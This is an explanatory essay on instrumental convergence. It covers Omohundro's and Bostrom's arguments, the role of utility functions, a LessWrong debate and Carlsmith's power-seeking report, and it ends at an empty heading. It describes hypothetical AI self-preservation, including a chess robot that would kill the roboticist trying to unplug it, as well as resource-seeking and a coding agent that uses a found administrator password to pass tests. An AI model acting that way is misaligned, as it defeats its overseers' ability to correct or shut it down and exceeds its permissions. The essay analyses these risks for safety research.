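# Instrumental convergence without a fixed utility function

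## The original argument and what the utility function does in it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and control over their surroundings. The idea comes from AI safety, where researchers use it to predict some of a capable machine's behaviour without knowing its goal. For example, a program that plays chess and one that calculates digits of pi have different goals, but neither can make progress once somebody switches it off, and both do better with more computing power. If the same holds for most goals, a machine with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully.

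Two papers gave the claim of instrumental convergence its standard form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the idea and stated it more carefully. Both pictured an agent with a lasting goal, and Omohundro expected that goal to end up as a utility function, a scoring rule of the kind economists use. Many of today's AI agents run on language models, which receive a new objective with each task. Joseph Carlsmith later restated the argument for any system that makes and executes plans toward its objectives. How much of the original argument applies to agents without a lasting goal depends on what that goal, and the utility function in particular, contributed to it.

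### Goals, utility and a small calculation

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps reach another goal. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, illustrates the difference with air travel. Everybody on an aeroplane has a ticket, but we don't need to assume that passengers have a separate urge to buy tickets, since they want to be somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. "Objective" is a broader term for whatever outcome or criterion a system is currently planning toward, whether the system keeps it for years or for ten minutes.

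A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Since most actions can turn out in several ways, the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability that the action brings it about, and adds up the products. The result is the action's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the number the utility function assigns to that outcome. An expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest total.

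Suppose a chess program's utility is the number of games it wins. It has time for 100 more games and wins half of those it plays, so playing on has an expected utility of 50. It could spend the time of 20 games getting a faster processor, which would raise its chance of winning each remaining game to 70 per cent. It would then expect to win 56 of the remaining 80 games, so it should get the processor. The processor is an instrumental goal because the utility function counts only wins, and getting the processor increases the expected number of wins. If the program had time for only 30 games, getting the processor would leave 10 games and 7 expected wins, compared with 15 from playing on, so it should not get the processor. The two plans have the same expected utility when there is time for 70 games.

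### How a language model gets its objective

Nobody gives a language model a utility function of this kind when assigning it a task. A language model is a neural network that developers have trained to predict the next fragment of text from the text before it, and then trained further to follow instructions. It starts a task with a prompt, which usually combines standing instructions from the company that runs the service with a request from the user. The prompt includes the objective, such as fixing a bug or finding a cheaper supplier. The model then writes its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text so far, including the objective.

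To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that runs the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a file edit, and adds the results to the text. The model reads the results and writes the next command, and can work toward the stated objective this way for hundreds of steps. When the task ends, the program discards the text, except for any notes it saves, and the next task begins with a new prompt. The network's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same from one task to the next.

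The objective is therefore a task-supplied objective, which is contained in the text and lasts as long as the text does. A model may also have lasting tendencies from its training, and researchers disagree about whether any of them counts as a final goal. But the instruction to fix the bug is clearly not a final goal. It comes from outside the model, leaves a great deal unspecified, and gives no scores for the outcomes it does not mention.

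### Omohundro's route to the utility function

Omohundro predicted what he called "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) starts by defining an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This starting point contains no utility function, and it allows any goal and any machinery, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms.

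Such a system can act on its own software and hardware. Changes there matter more than most because they affect everything the system does afterwards, so the benefit of a more efficient algorithm or the damage from a botched edit is permanent. In the 2008 paper, Omohundro distinguishes two ways an edit can go wrong. It may stop the system from working, so that it can no longer promote its goals, or it may garble the internal description of those goals, so that the system's later actions fail to achieve its present ones. He observes that either result would be a catastrophe by the system's present standards, and infers that a capable system will study its own workings closely before it alters them.

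Omohundro thinks it is hopeless for designers to try to forbid self-modification. If a system could reach its goals better by changing itself, he argues, it will look for ways around the barrier. It might build a second program that performs the forbidden computation, or add a new layer on top of its own code and modify only that layer. This assumes that the system is very capable and that it is willing to get around its makers' restrictions, which the argument has not yet established.

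He then moves from self-modification to the goals themselves. Designers may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. A system that can foresee its own future will see that later versions of itself will also make modifications, so it should state its present goals clearly to ensure that those modifications serve them. Realistic situations also contain conflicts between goals. If the chess player is also meant to play checkers, it needs some way of weighing a game of one against a game of the other, and a utility function provides it.

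Omohundro justifies using a utility function with the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann in the 1940s. As he summarizes it, an agent must behave as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, given some estimate of the probabilities, or it can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She pays for each leg, arrives back where she started, and is willing to repeat the trip. Business competition and natural selection put pressure only on inconsistencies that are currently being exploited. Omohundro argues that a system that inspects its own design can look for every weakness that anyone might ever exploit and will remove those it can fix without too much effort, so it would end up close to the rational agent of economic theory.

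The utility function thus enters halfway through the argument, as something the system works out for itself. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), a later paper from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives a second argument for a utility function that does not depend on self-improvement. It considers a missile defence system that must decide which incoming missiles to target. It argues that for tasks this important, designers will want a system that does not contradict itself, so they will build one that maximizes expected utility.

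Once a system has a utility function, it has a reason to protect it. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against everything it had valued. He allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function must be stored in physical memory. A function might refer to its own stored value, so that changing the stored value is the best way to satisfy it. It might take up so much storage that the benefit of deleting rarely used parts outweighs the loss. And an agent in a conflict might add a preference for retribution, even at a loss to itself, and show this to its opponents as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. He regards the first two as unlikely in practice.

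Omohundro's argument ends with self-protection and resources. A chess robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so actions that let this happen score very low. The resources are space, time, matter and energy, and Arbital quotes him as writing, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." These last steps depend little on the middle of the argument. The reasoning about the off-switch still holds if "score very low" is replaced with "are bad for the goal". The theorem matters much more to Omohundro's claim that systems will become consistent, explicit about their goals and protective of them than to his claim that being switched off is an obstacle.

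Omohundro later reversed the order. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) begins with a robot that already has a utility function, which rewards winning chess games against good players, and derives self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement from it. Omohundro predicts that if the roboticist persists in trying to unplug the robot, it will try to kill him, because the chess function gives no negative weight to murder. This prediction depends on the utility function having only one term. Omohundro also concedes that systems will sometimes accept changes to their goals when the alternative is worse. For example, a very poor system might sell a modification to its goals, and a defeated military system would prefer altered goals to destruction.

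### Whether self-improvement leads to a utility function

The inference from "has a goal" to "will acquire a utility function" is the most contestable part of the 2008 argument. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh consider a weak thesis, that an AI of generic design could end up with Omohundro's drives, and find it nearly certain because every step makes the system better at its initial goal. They find hidden assumptions in the strong thesis, that such an AI very likely would end up with those drives.

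The theorem shows that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is exploitable in principle, but there are four grounds for doubting that such an agent has enough reason to change. Fully calculating expected utilities takes more computation than any real machine can do, so the gains from becoming rational are only partial. An agent that began with a loose bundle of values might judge the conversion dangerous, since a maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function omits, and a value omitted by mistake would be permanently lost. Exploitability in theory may also do little harm in practice. People buy extended warranties, for example, but they do not repeatedly lose money to the same trick. Finally, agents in a stable group might all agree to forgo strict rationality to keep the group cohesive.

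Omohundro partly anticipated the first and third objections, since he limited the repairs to those that don't require too many resources. The second is harder for him to answer because it uses his own premise that an agent takes great care not to garble its goals. Such an agent has reason to be wary of translating them into a new format.

Armstrong and his colleagues point out that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, if the function can be arbitrarily complicated and obscure. Calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer therefore predicts nothing without a further assumption about the function. People usually assume, often tacitly, that it is simple. Armstrong and his colleagues also offer humans as counterexamples to the instrumental convergence thesis, since many people reject high-powered careers or trade mental sharpness for pleasure. A commenter under the post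 replied that the thesis predicts exactly this kind of trade of an instrumental good for a final one, just as people who earn money in order to spend it might spend their wages on a trip to Tahiti. The reply is a fair answer to the pleasure example, but it doesn't address the observation that hardly anyone tries to become a utility maximizer.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, raises a different objection, to the start of the argument. It holds that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, the positions and moves of chess. Plans for resisting a roboticist lie outside that space, so the program cannot represent them. This is correct about ordinary chess engines, and more computing power alone would not change it. The post goes on to raise the obvious reply,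 that a system's search space could take in more of the world. Omohundro's definition already assumes such a system, since his takes actions in the world and predicts their effects. But the objection does show that being very good at a goal does not by itself enable a system to make such predictions. Arbital likewise grants that a program will not find "acquire more computing power" a useful strategy unless it understands that it is a program and that programs do better with more computing power.

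### Bostrom's thesis and his five instrumental goals

Four years after Omohundro, Bostrom reached similar conclusions with a shorter argument based on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, could go together with more or less any final goal. A machine's intelligence therefore gives no clue to its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis allows some prediction anyway. According to this thesis, one can identify several instrumental values for which "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", over a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. The quoted clause is about what would help an agent, so the inference to what agents will do holds only if they notice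 what would help and have no better reason to refrain.

Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The first item on Bostrom's list is self-preservation. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can help achieve it later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom states the condition about the future at the outset.

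Bostrom next discusses goal-content integrity, the preservation of one's final goals. An agent is more likely to work for its present final goals in the future if it still has them. He restricts this to final goals because any competent agent changes its subgoals as it learns. For software, he considers goal preservation more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself or switch bodies may lose little when one copy ends, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

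Yet Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose. To gain others' trust, it may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal that they can verify. Others may have preferences about its goals, which it has reason to satisfy or to frustrate. One of its final goals may concern its own goals, for example to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. And storing some part of its utility function may take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. The fourth circumstance matches one of Omohundro's exceptions, and the first overlaps with his retribution case.

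Cognitive enhancement, the third item, helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Bostrom departs from Omohundro here. He describes how a clever bookmaker can drain money from somebody whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, but he denies that this gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by staying inconsistent and saves effort. The same reasoning applies to preferences, which Omohundro's example is about, and it removes the main support for the claim that intelligent systems will turn themselves into utility maximizers. More intelligence is not always useful either. An agent with reliable advisers may not want it, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock.

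The fourth goal is better technology, which lets an agent produce more of what it values from the same inputs, though developing and learning to use it takes resources. The fifth is resources, because mature technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest concerns would want a great deal of them. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences for it and computers to plan its affairs. He also qualifies this claim. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack an efficient way to do it, and an agent with rivals of similar power faces strategic complications that, he admits, nobody fully understands.

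None of the five reasons relies on a utility function. The phrase appears in the exception about storage, and the expected-utility maximizer appears in a footnote about an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. If this agent maximizes expected utility, it can always use more resources to check again that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check brings a smaller benefit, but the agent will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. This is the only place in Bostrom's paper where the argument needs maximization rather than an ordinary lasting goal, since a person who wanted 32 paperclips would stop after counting them once or twice.

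### Five premises, and what a fixed utility function supplies

The argument that Omohundro and Bostrom share rests on five premises, though neither author sets it out in this form.

1. Usefulness: survival, resources and control raise the chance of reaching most goals.
2. Planning: the system chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing these with an objective.
3. Persistence: the system holds the same objective long enough to gain power and then use it.
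4. Scope: the objective reaches far enough in time and size for extra power to pay off.
5. Weighing: nothing else the system responds to outweighs what it would gain from power.

A fixed utility function guarantees that the agent's goal persists, because the same rule scores today's outcomes and next year's. An agent that gives something up to acquire a processor will therefore still be pursuing the same goal when the processor starts to make up for the sacrifice. In the chess example, the program sacrifices 10 expected wins and recovers them at a rate of 0.2 per game, which takes 50 games. If somebody gives the program a different task after the tenth game, the sacrifice is a net loss in chess wins. Omohundro and Bostrom each argue for persistence rather than simply assuming it, on the grounds that agents will defend their goals. But their arguments start from a goal that already concerns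 the future. An objective that covers only this afternoon's work gives the agent no reason to preserve that objective past the afternoon.

An agent that uses its utility function to choose also plans, because computing expected utility means predicting results and scoring them. But the theorem only concerns agents that behave as if they maximized something, and a system could do that without predicting anything, for instance by following a long list of rules that someone else worked out in advance. Arbital uses "maximizer" in this looser sense, as an outside observer's description of any agent that is very good at reaching its goal.

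A utility function can't establish that a means is useful for most goals, because that is a claim about the world and about goals in general. Some utility functions give a high score to being switched off. To show that agents will converge on a means, one also has to show that nothing outside it serves most goals better, a requirement that Arbital adds and that loose statements of the argument tend to skip. For example, paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but she shouldn't pay it if someone else sells a ticket for $400. It is plausible that something as general as "acquire resources" meets this requirement, but much less so for narrower strategies. A later line of theorems tries to make the claim exact.

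How many resources an agent has a use for depends on what its utility function scores. The chess program with 30 games left has a perfectly good utility function and no use for the processor. Nearly all the examples in this literature involve agents that count something without limit, such as wins, paperclips or digits of pi, which is why those agents always have a use for more resources. Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips shows that a strict maximizer can keep using resources to check that it has met even a small goal, but only if the extra checking sacrifices nothing it cares about.

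The utility function has its subtlest effect on the weighing premise, because anything that can count against an action must already be in the function. If the chess program's function also deducts 10 points for obtaining a processor without permission, the value of the detour falls from 56 to 46 and the program plays on. If the function contains only wins, no such deduction is possible and the weighing premise holds automatically. Omohundro's killer robot depends on this second case, as he acknowledges when he recommends building prosocial terms into the function. Arbital gives the example of someone who finds a particular oak extremely valuable and so will not cut it down for timber, even if doing so would serve most other possible sets of preferences. A language model has no such complete list of considerations. The prompt supplies the objective, but training and the operator's other instructions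 also shape what the model does, and no function fixes in advance how much each of them counts.

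## Carlsmith's 2021 restatement: planning toward an objective

Instrumental convergence could still hold for an agent that has no utility function, but something else must then lead the agent to notice that power is useful and to act on it. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains an early argument that most minds have no such thing. The post accepts that a maximizer of a simple utility function would protect itself and gather resources, but claims that most possible minds have no goals in the sense that the argument for instrumental convergence requires. It agrees with Armstrong and his colleagues that nothing follows from the fact that one may be able to write a utility function for any agent, since the function could be as complicated as the agent itself.

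The author imagines searching possible programs for one that can run a paperclip factory. Some program that passes this test will go on to turn the universe into paperclips. Others will run the factory and, when nothing is left to do, shut down, sit in an empty loop or write Harry Potter fan fiction. The author expects a typical program found this way to do about as much as the test required, because the search selected only for passing it. The author admits that this claim about possible minds is unverified, and that simple maximizers might be the smallest programs that pass, in which case a search would find them more often than one would like.

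A commenter replied that a utility function isn't necessary. It is enough for a program to do something like backchaining, which means working backward from a desired outcome to the steps that would bring it about. Such a program can recognize that having a lot of power would let it choose from a much larger set of outcomes, so acquiring power will come up as a step toward a great many of them. The commenter also thought most competent programs would do some backchaining because it is so useful, whereas few would contain a separate utility function and a maximizer for it.

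The author was not convinced, and argued that a paperclip machine could understand that destroying the Earth would yield paperclips, care little for humans, and still not do it. Understanding consequences does not make a program choose a goal, find the best plan for it and carry that plan out. The commenter then narrowed the claim to agents that plan to reach imagined futures and have some preferences, perhaps implicit, among those futures. The author gave the same counterexample as in the Utrecht post, a chess program that searches for ways to win only among chess moves. Another commenter answered that such a program does converge, but only within chess, where it will keep returning to any sub-plan that serves many other plans. A dangerous program would differ by making plans about the physical world.

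Other commenters objected to the idea of a random mind. They pointed out that developers don't deploy programs at random but choose ones that achieve something, and these are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. This is the strongest objection, because the post's reassurance depends on dangerous minds being rare among all the programs that could pass a test, and developers don't sample those programs evenly. The author replied that a program can do something without having it as a goal. The exchange ended without agreement on how much planning is enough for instrumental convergence to apply.

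### An argument that avoids utility maximization

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made the report public in April 2021, and it appeared as a preprint the following year. He assigned probabilities to a chain of premises: people become able to build systems of a dangerous kind and have strong incentives to do so; systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive to deploy; some deployed systems seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage; the problem grows until nearly everyone is disempowered; and this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. His overall estimate was about 5 per cent, which he raised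 to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Instrumental convergence is part of his argument that safe systems would be harder to build.

Carlsmith wrote that he wanted to avoid relying on models of utility function maximization and to account for objections raised since machine learning became prominent in AI. He also gave less attention than some earlier writers to repeated self-improvement, which Omohundro had used to argue that AI systems would come to have utility functions.

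### Three properties

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not match humans at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. This condition limits the argument to systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. Carlsmith set it low enough to include some systems that would not be very threatening, because he knew of no threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for risk.

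Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. She has a picture of how her actions lead to outcomes and chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly by her criteria. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove, by contrast, is more like a reflex. Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" to "trying" because people readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food but are less inclined to say that it is planning to.

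People dispute whether even humans really work this way, and Carlsmith does not try to settle the matter. He requires only that a system do something "close enough" to it for us to make similar predictions about its behaviour. This standard sets no condition on the system's algorithm or on how it represents its objectives, so the system could run an explicit search over sequences of actions or be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

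By this standard, AlphaGo is an agentic planner, and so is MuZero, which learns a model of a game to plan its moves. The definition excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. Carlsmith left two cases open. AlphaStar follows complex strategies in the video game StarCraft, but it may not represent the long-term consequences of its actions. GPT-3, an early large language model, might do some planning as it generates text, but nobody could tell from the text alone. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a system an agentic planner unless it writes the plan to promote its own objectives. The agents that developers now build around language models come closer to the definition than GPT-3 did, because they carry out the steps they write and revise them when a step fails.

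A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses for planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, the system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use this knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. The chess program in the LessWrong example plans only over chess moves, so it is an agentic planner without strategic awareness, and Carlsmith's argument does not apply to it. But he doubts that it will be easy to keep systems this ignorant. Training a system on huge amounts of internet text, as developers of language models do, seems to him a poor way to limit what it understands about its situation.

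He also argues that people will want to build such systems. Planning with a good model of the world is a powerful way to get things done, especially in new situations that allow little trial and error, and many of the tasks people want to automate are like this. Planning might also emerge as a by-product of training on other tasks, or training general planners might be the most efficient way to automate many tasks. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, which was also why the LessWrong commenter expected backchaining to be common. But Carlsmith thinks predictions that a task will require human-like abilities have often been wrong. For example, one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, yet in 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 did any.

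### What the definition does not require

Carlsmith does not assume that an agentic planner contains an explicit objective function or is usefully described as maximizing expected utility. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances, and they need not reduce to a few things that it values for their own sake. It may plan in some circumstances and not in others, and it may be hard to tell which. It need not be able to modify itself or to learn while in use. It may have very few ways of acting on the world, so a system that only answers questions can qualify, and its plans may concern only how to distribute its own computation during a task.

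A system can also plan toward an objective that none of its parts has. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term strategy. One system could generate plans, a second could predict their effect on earnings, a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into sub-tasks. None of these systems needs to have the company's earnings as its objective, but together they would plan toward it with strategic awareness. Carlsmith is responding partly to Eric Drexler, who had proposed that advanced AI might consist of many task-specific services instead of general agents. Dividing the work this way lets people do some of it, including the oversight, but Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those parts too as human slowness becomes a greater disadvantage.

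The last item on the list is that planning need not be "ongoing" or "open-ended". Carlsmith adds in a footnote that something can be an agentic planner when given a task but have no objectives otherwise, and that it can plan in order to take just one action. This comes close to describing a language-model agent whose objective comes from its task. Such an agent may be an APS system even if it has no lasting goal.

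This does not show that the agent would have a reason to seek power. Carlsmith no longer requires every agent in his argument to have a long-term objective, but he still thinks the time horizon matters. In discussing short-term or "myopic" objectives as a safety measure, he calls planners with long-term objectives the most paradigmatically dangerous kind. They have time to acquire power that humans are not offering, and their long horizon can justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well to get deployed. Myopic planners have much less reason to do things that benefit them only in the long run, and he thinks they are more likely to give up a form of power once they have finished with it.

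He doubts, however, that developers can rely on short-term objectives. An extremely capable system could do a lot of harm quickly, and how short a time is safe changes as systems become able to do more in it. He expects people to want agents that run factories, companies and scientific experiments over long periods. Training may also produce long-term objectives that developers didn't intend, particularly when the training tasks involve many sequential steps. Carlsmith returned to the question of time horizons in a 2025 revision of his argument.

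### A hypothesis about misaligned systems

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it wrongly predicted a stock's price is not misaligned, since it was pursuing the right objective badly. Misaligned behaviour typically looks competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

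Designers could give a system a problematic objective by using a proxy, a measure that usually but not always matches what they want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system learned to drive a racing boat in circles because its trainers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. A system can also acquire the wrong objective even when its trainers reward the right thing. Suppose they reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to look for green arrows, and in a maze with the arrow elsewhere, it would walk past the exit to reach the arrow.

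Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if it would not behave in a misaligned way on any input that the basic physical conditions of our universe allow. An input is information that reaches the system through the intended channels, such as a text prompt, so tampering with the system's weights does not count. A system is fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any of these inputs. Misaligned power-seeking means trying to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

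Carlsmith's Instrumental Convergence hypothesis concerns APS systems that are less than fully aligned. If some of such a system's misaligned behaviour involves agentic planning, with strategic awareness, toward problematic objectives, then "in general and by default" we should expect the system to be less than fully PS-aligned too.

This hypothesis is narrower than Bostrom's thesis, which covers sufficiently intelligent agents with almost any final goal, including goals their designers would be happy with. Carlsmith's prediction covers only systems whose planning already serves a problematic objective. He grants that a system with good objectives will also have incentives to seek some forms of power, but its objectives can specify which forms are acceptable. For instance, a purchasing agent that asks its manager for a larger budget is seeking power in a broad sense, but its designers may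 well have intended this. It is less clear whether a user's harmless request, such as fixing a bug, can ever count as a problematic objective.

The hypothesis could be true of a system that never engages in misaligned power-seeking in actual use. A system is less than fully PS-aligned if it would engage in misaligned power-seeking on even one physically possible input, and it may never receive such an input. Carlsmith therefore calls a system "practically PS-aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive. He says that practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but he regards it as a warning sign if designers are building something that would seize power from them in some possible situation and are relying on that situation not to arise.

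### Why power would help: options

Carlsmith believes the hypothesis because he thinks power is extremely useful for achieving objectives. He admits that this is true "almost by definition", because by power he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Whether particular things, such as money, computing power, infrastructure and social influence, are power in this sense is an empirical question, and he thinks experience shows that they are.

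We can think of power as the number of options an agent has. If an agent prefers some outcomes to others, having more options makes it more likely that a preferred outcome is among them, other things being equal. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". Suppose that an agent's objective gives every outcome a random score between 0 and 1. With n outcomes available, the best score is on average n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one outcome, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. Two extra options therefore raise this average by 0.25 for an agent that has one option, but by less than 0.02 for an agent that has nine. If gaining options takes any effort, an agent that already has plenty may do better without more. More options don't help an agent that can already reach the outcome it ranks highest.

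Carlsmith cites a hide-and-seek experiment by OpenAI as early evidence that AI systems discover the usefulness of resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated world, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got any direct reward for touching the blocks and ramps in that world. The hiders still learned to block the entrances to their room. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp in the room before the seekers could reach it. The hiders had no use for the ramp themselves, so they were denying a resource to an opponent. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning the players did. The trainers also did not try to discourage resource-gathering, and the experiment seems to have been testing whether players would learn to use tools. The result therefore supports the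 claim that resources are useful, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do after being trained not to take them.

Carlsmith adopts the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list as examples of power, and adds that an agent may also have reason to promote copies of itself or other agents with similar objectives. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* has since challenged one of the five, goal preservation. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, so abandoning the goal is not a failure of means-end rationality. A planner that judges plans by its present objective could still have a practical reason to protect that objective. If the criticism succeeds, it removes goal preservation from the list, but the arguments for survival and resources do not depend on that item.

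### A planner that ignores power

Carlsmith gives an example of misaligned behaviour without power-seeking. An AI system runs an electrical grid that its designers want to supply two towns, A and B, but a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm. But if the system does not seek power, for example by hacking into other computers to calculate better routes to town A or by resisting when operators try to take over, people can notice the problem and fix it, and the damage stays within the limits of the power the system already has.

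The hypothesis predicts that a more capable version of this system, one that plans strategically toward supplying only town A, would by default seek power on some inputs. Carlsmith accepts that it might not, because he regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that allows exceptions. The system might never consider plans that involve seeking power. He suggests this could happen because developers will presumably train strongly against any power-seeking they can observe, which might also teach systems not to think about it, while leaving other misaligned behaviour in place. If such systems turned out to be easy to build, he writes, it would be great news for safety.

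His doubt is about how selective the omission would have to be. The system plans for town A using a model of the world that accurately represents what more power would let it do. If more power would help town A, the system must ignore that part of its knowledge every time and still use the rest. Training might easily produce this kind of planning, but to Carlsmith it "feels" like a "delicate dance". This is an intuition, and he offers no experiment to support it.

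Ben Garfinkel suggested the counterexample that most people rarely consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing has successfully reinforced a rule against it. Carlsmith replies that it makes sense for people not to consider murder, since it usually wouldn't help them achieve their objectives, both because they object to it in itself and because of its other downsides. He expects that people whom murder would consistently help, such as sociopaths in a lawless place, would consider it much more often. If he is right, a habit of ignoring a whole class of plans is fragile wherever those plans would work. But such a habit is hard to tell from an objection to murder itself. The same difficulty arises with the grid system, which might ignore plans to gain power or might consider them and score them very low. Carlsmith says the distinction between these two cases is blurry.

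*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a later article, turns the dependence on the system's habits into a general objection. Zack M. Davis had remarked that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. The article responds that nobody can predict bad outcomes from AI without taking a stance on how AI systems tend to select plans. Carlsmith takes such a stance by assuming a system that selects plans for how well they serve its objectives. The disagreement is over how closely trained systems will fit this description.

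### Humans as counterexamples

Many humans plan strategically without showing much interest in power. People care about survival and some basic resources, but most do not pursue wealth or influence at all costs. This suggests that strategic planning alone does not lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith also quotes Steven Pinker's joke that women are an existing form of advanced intelligence with no urge to conquer.

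Carlsmith agrees that seeking power also takes the right capabilities, objectives and circumstances. Most people have roughly the same abilities as those around them, face laws and social pressure, and consider many ways of gaining power wrong. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it would take enormous effort and they would probably fail. But most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He concludes that almost all humans seek power in some circumstances, especially when they can get and keep it easily.

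This is a good defence of the hypothesis, which only requires that misaligned power-seeking occur on some possible input. However, it means that how often a system seeks power will depend on how much it would lose by doing so and how averse it is to breaking rules. Carlsmith notes that this also helps safety, because the conditions that restrain people might restrain a system that is not fully aligned.

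Other critics, among them Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, argue that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will not share this history. Carlsmith finds that some versions of this objection miss the argument, which rests on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives rather than on the fact that humans seek it. That usefulness would give a planner a reason to want power whatever its origins. Some ways of training AI also resemble evolution, such as making many agents compete in a shared environment. He takes more seriously the suggestion that training systems not to seek power may not be very hard if developers try, since evolution made no such effort. His report lists several difficulties with this, including the problems with proxies and training, but he does not claim to have ruled it out.

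### The prediction, and a warning about its terms

The hypothesis rests on a pattern of prediction that Carlsmith sets out for a single circumstance C:

1. In C, the system would be planning toward a problematic objective.
2. Seeking power in C would promote that objective.
3. The models that the system uses for planning enable it to recognize this.

If all three conditions hold, we should expect the system to seek power in C by default. The pattern covers one circumstance at a time, so the system needs to have the objective only in that circumstance, and the objective might come from a prompt. The second condition still includes the persistence and scope premises, because seeking power promotes an objective only if the system can use the power before the task ends and has enough left to do with it. The phrase "by default" contains the weighing premise.

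Suppose a coding agent's objective is to make a set of tests pass. The tests fail because the agent has no access to a database, but it finds an administrator's password in a file and can work out that using the password would make them pass. If making the tests pass by any means is its whole objective, the pattern predicts that it will use the password. If it instead stops and asks the user, one could say that its objective included staying within its permissions, so the second condition was false, or that its training outweighed the default. Both explanations fit the pattern, and it makes a firm prediction only if we can identify the agent's objective before we see what it does.

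Carlsmith names this part of the argument as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. He says that he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness. This makes it easy to slide between a weak and a strong sense of the terms. One might call a system a planner in the weak sense, because it completes long tasks, and then predict that it will seek power, which follows only from a stronger sense. An agent's success at ordinary tasks is some evidence that it selects actions for their results. But finding out whether it also does so when the useful action is forbidden requires observing it in such a situation.

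### A version without agency or goals

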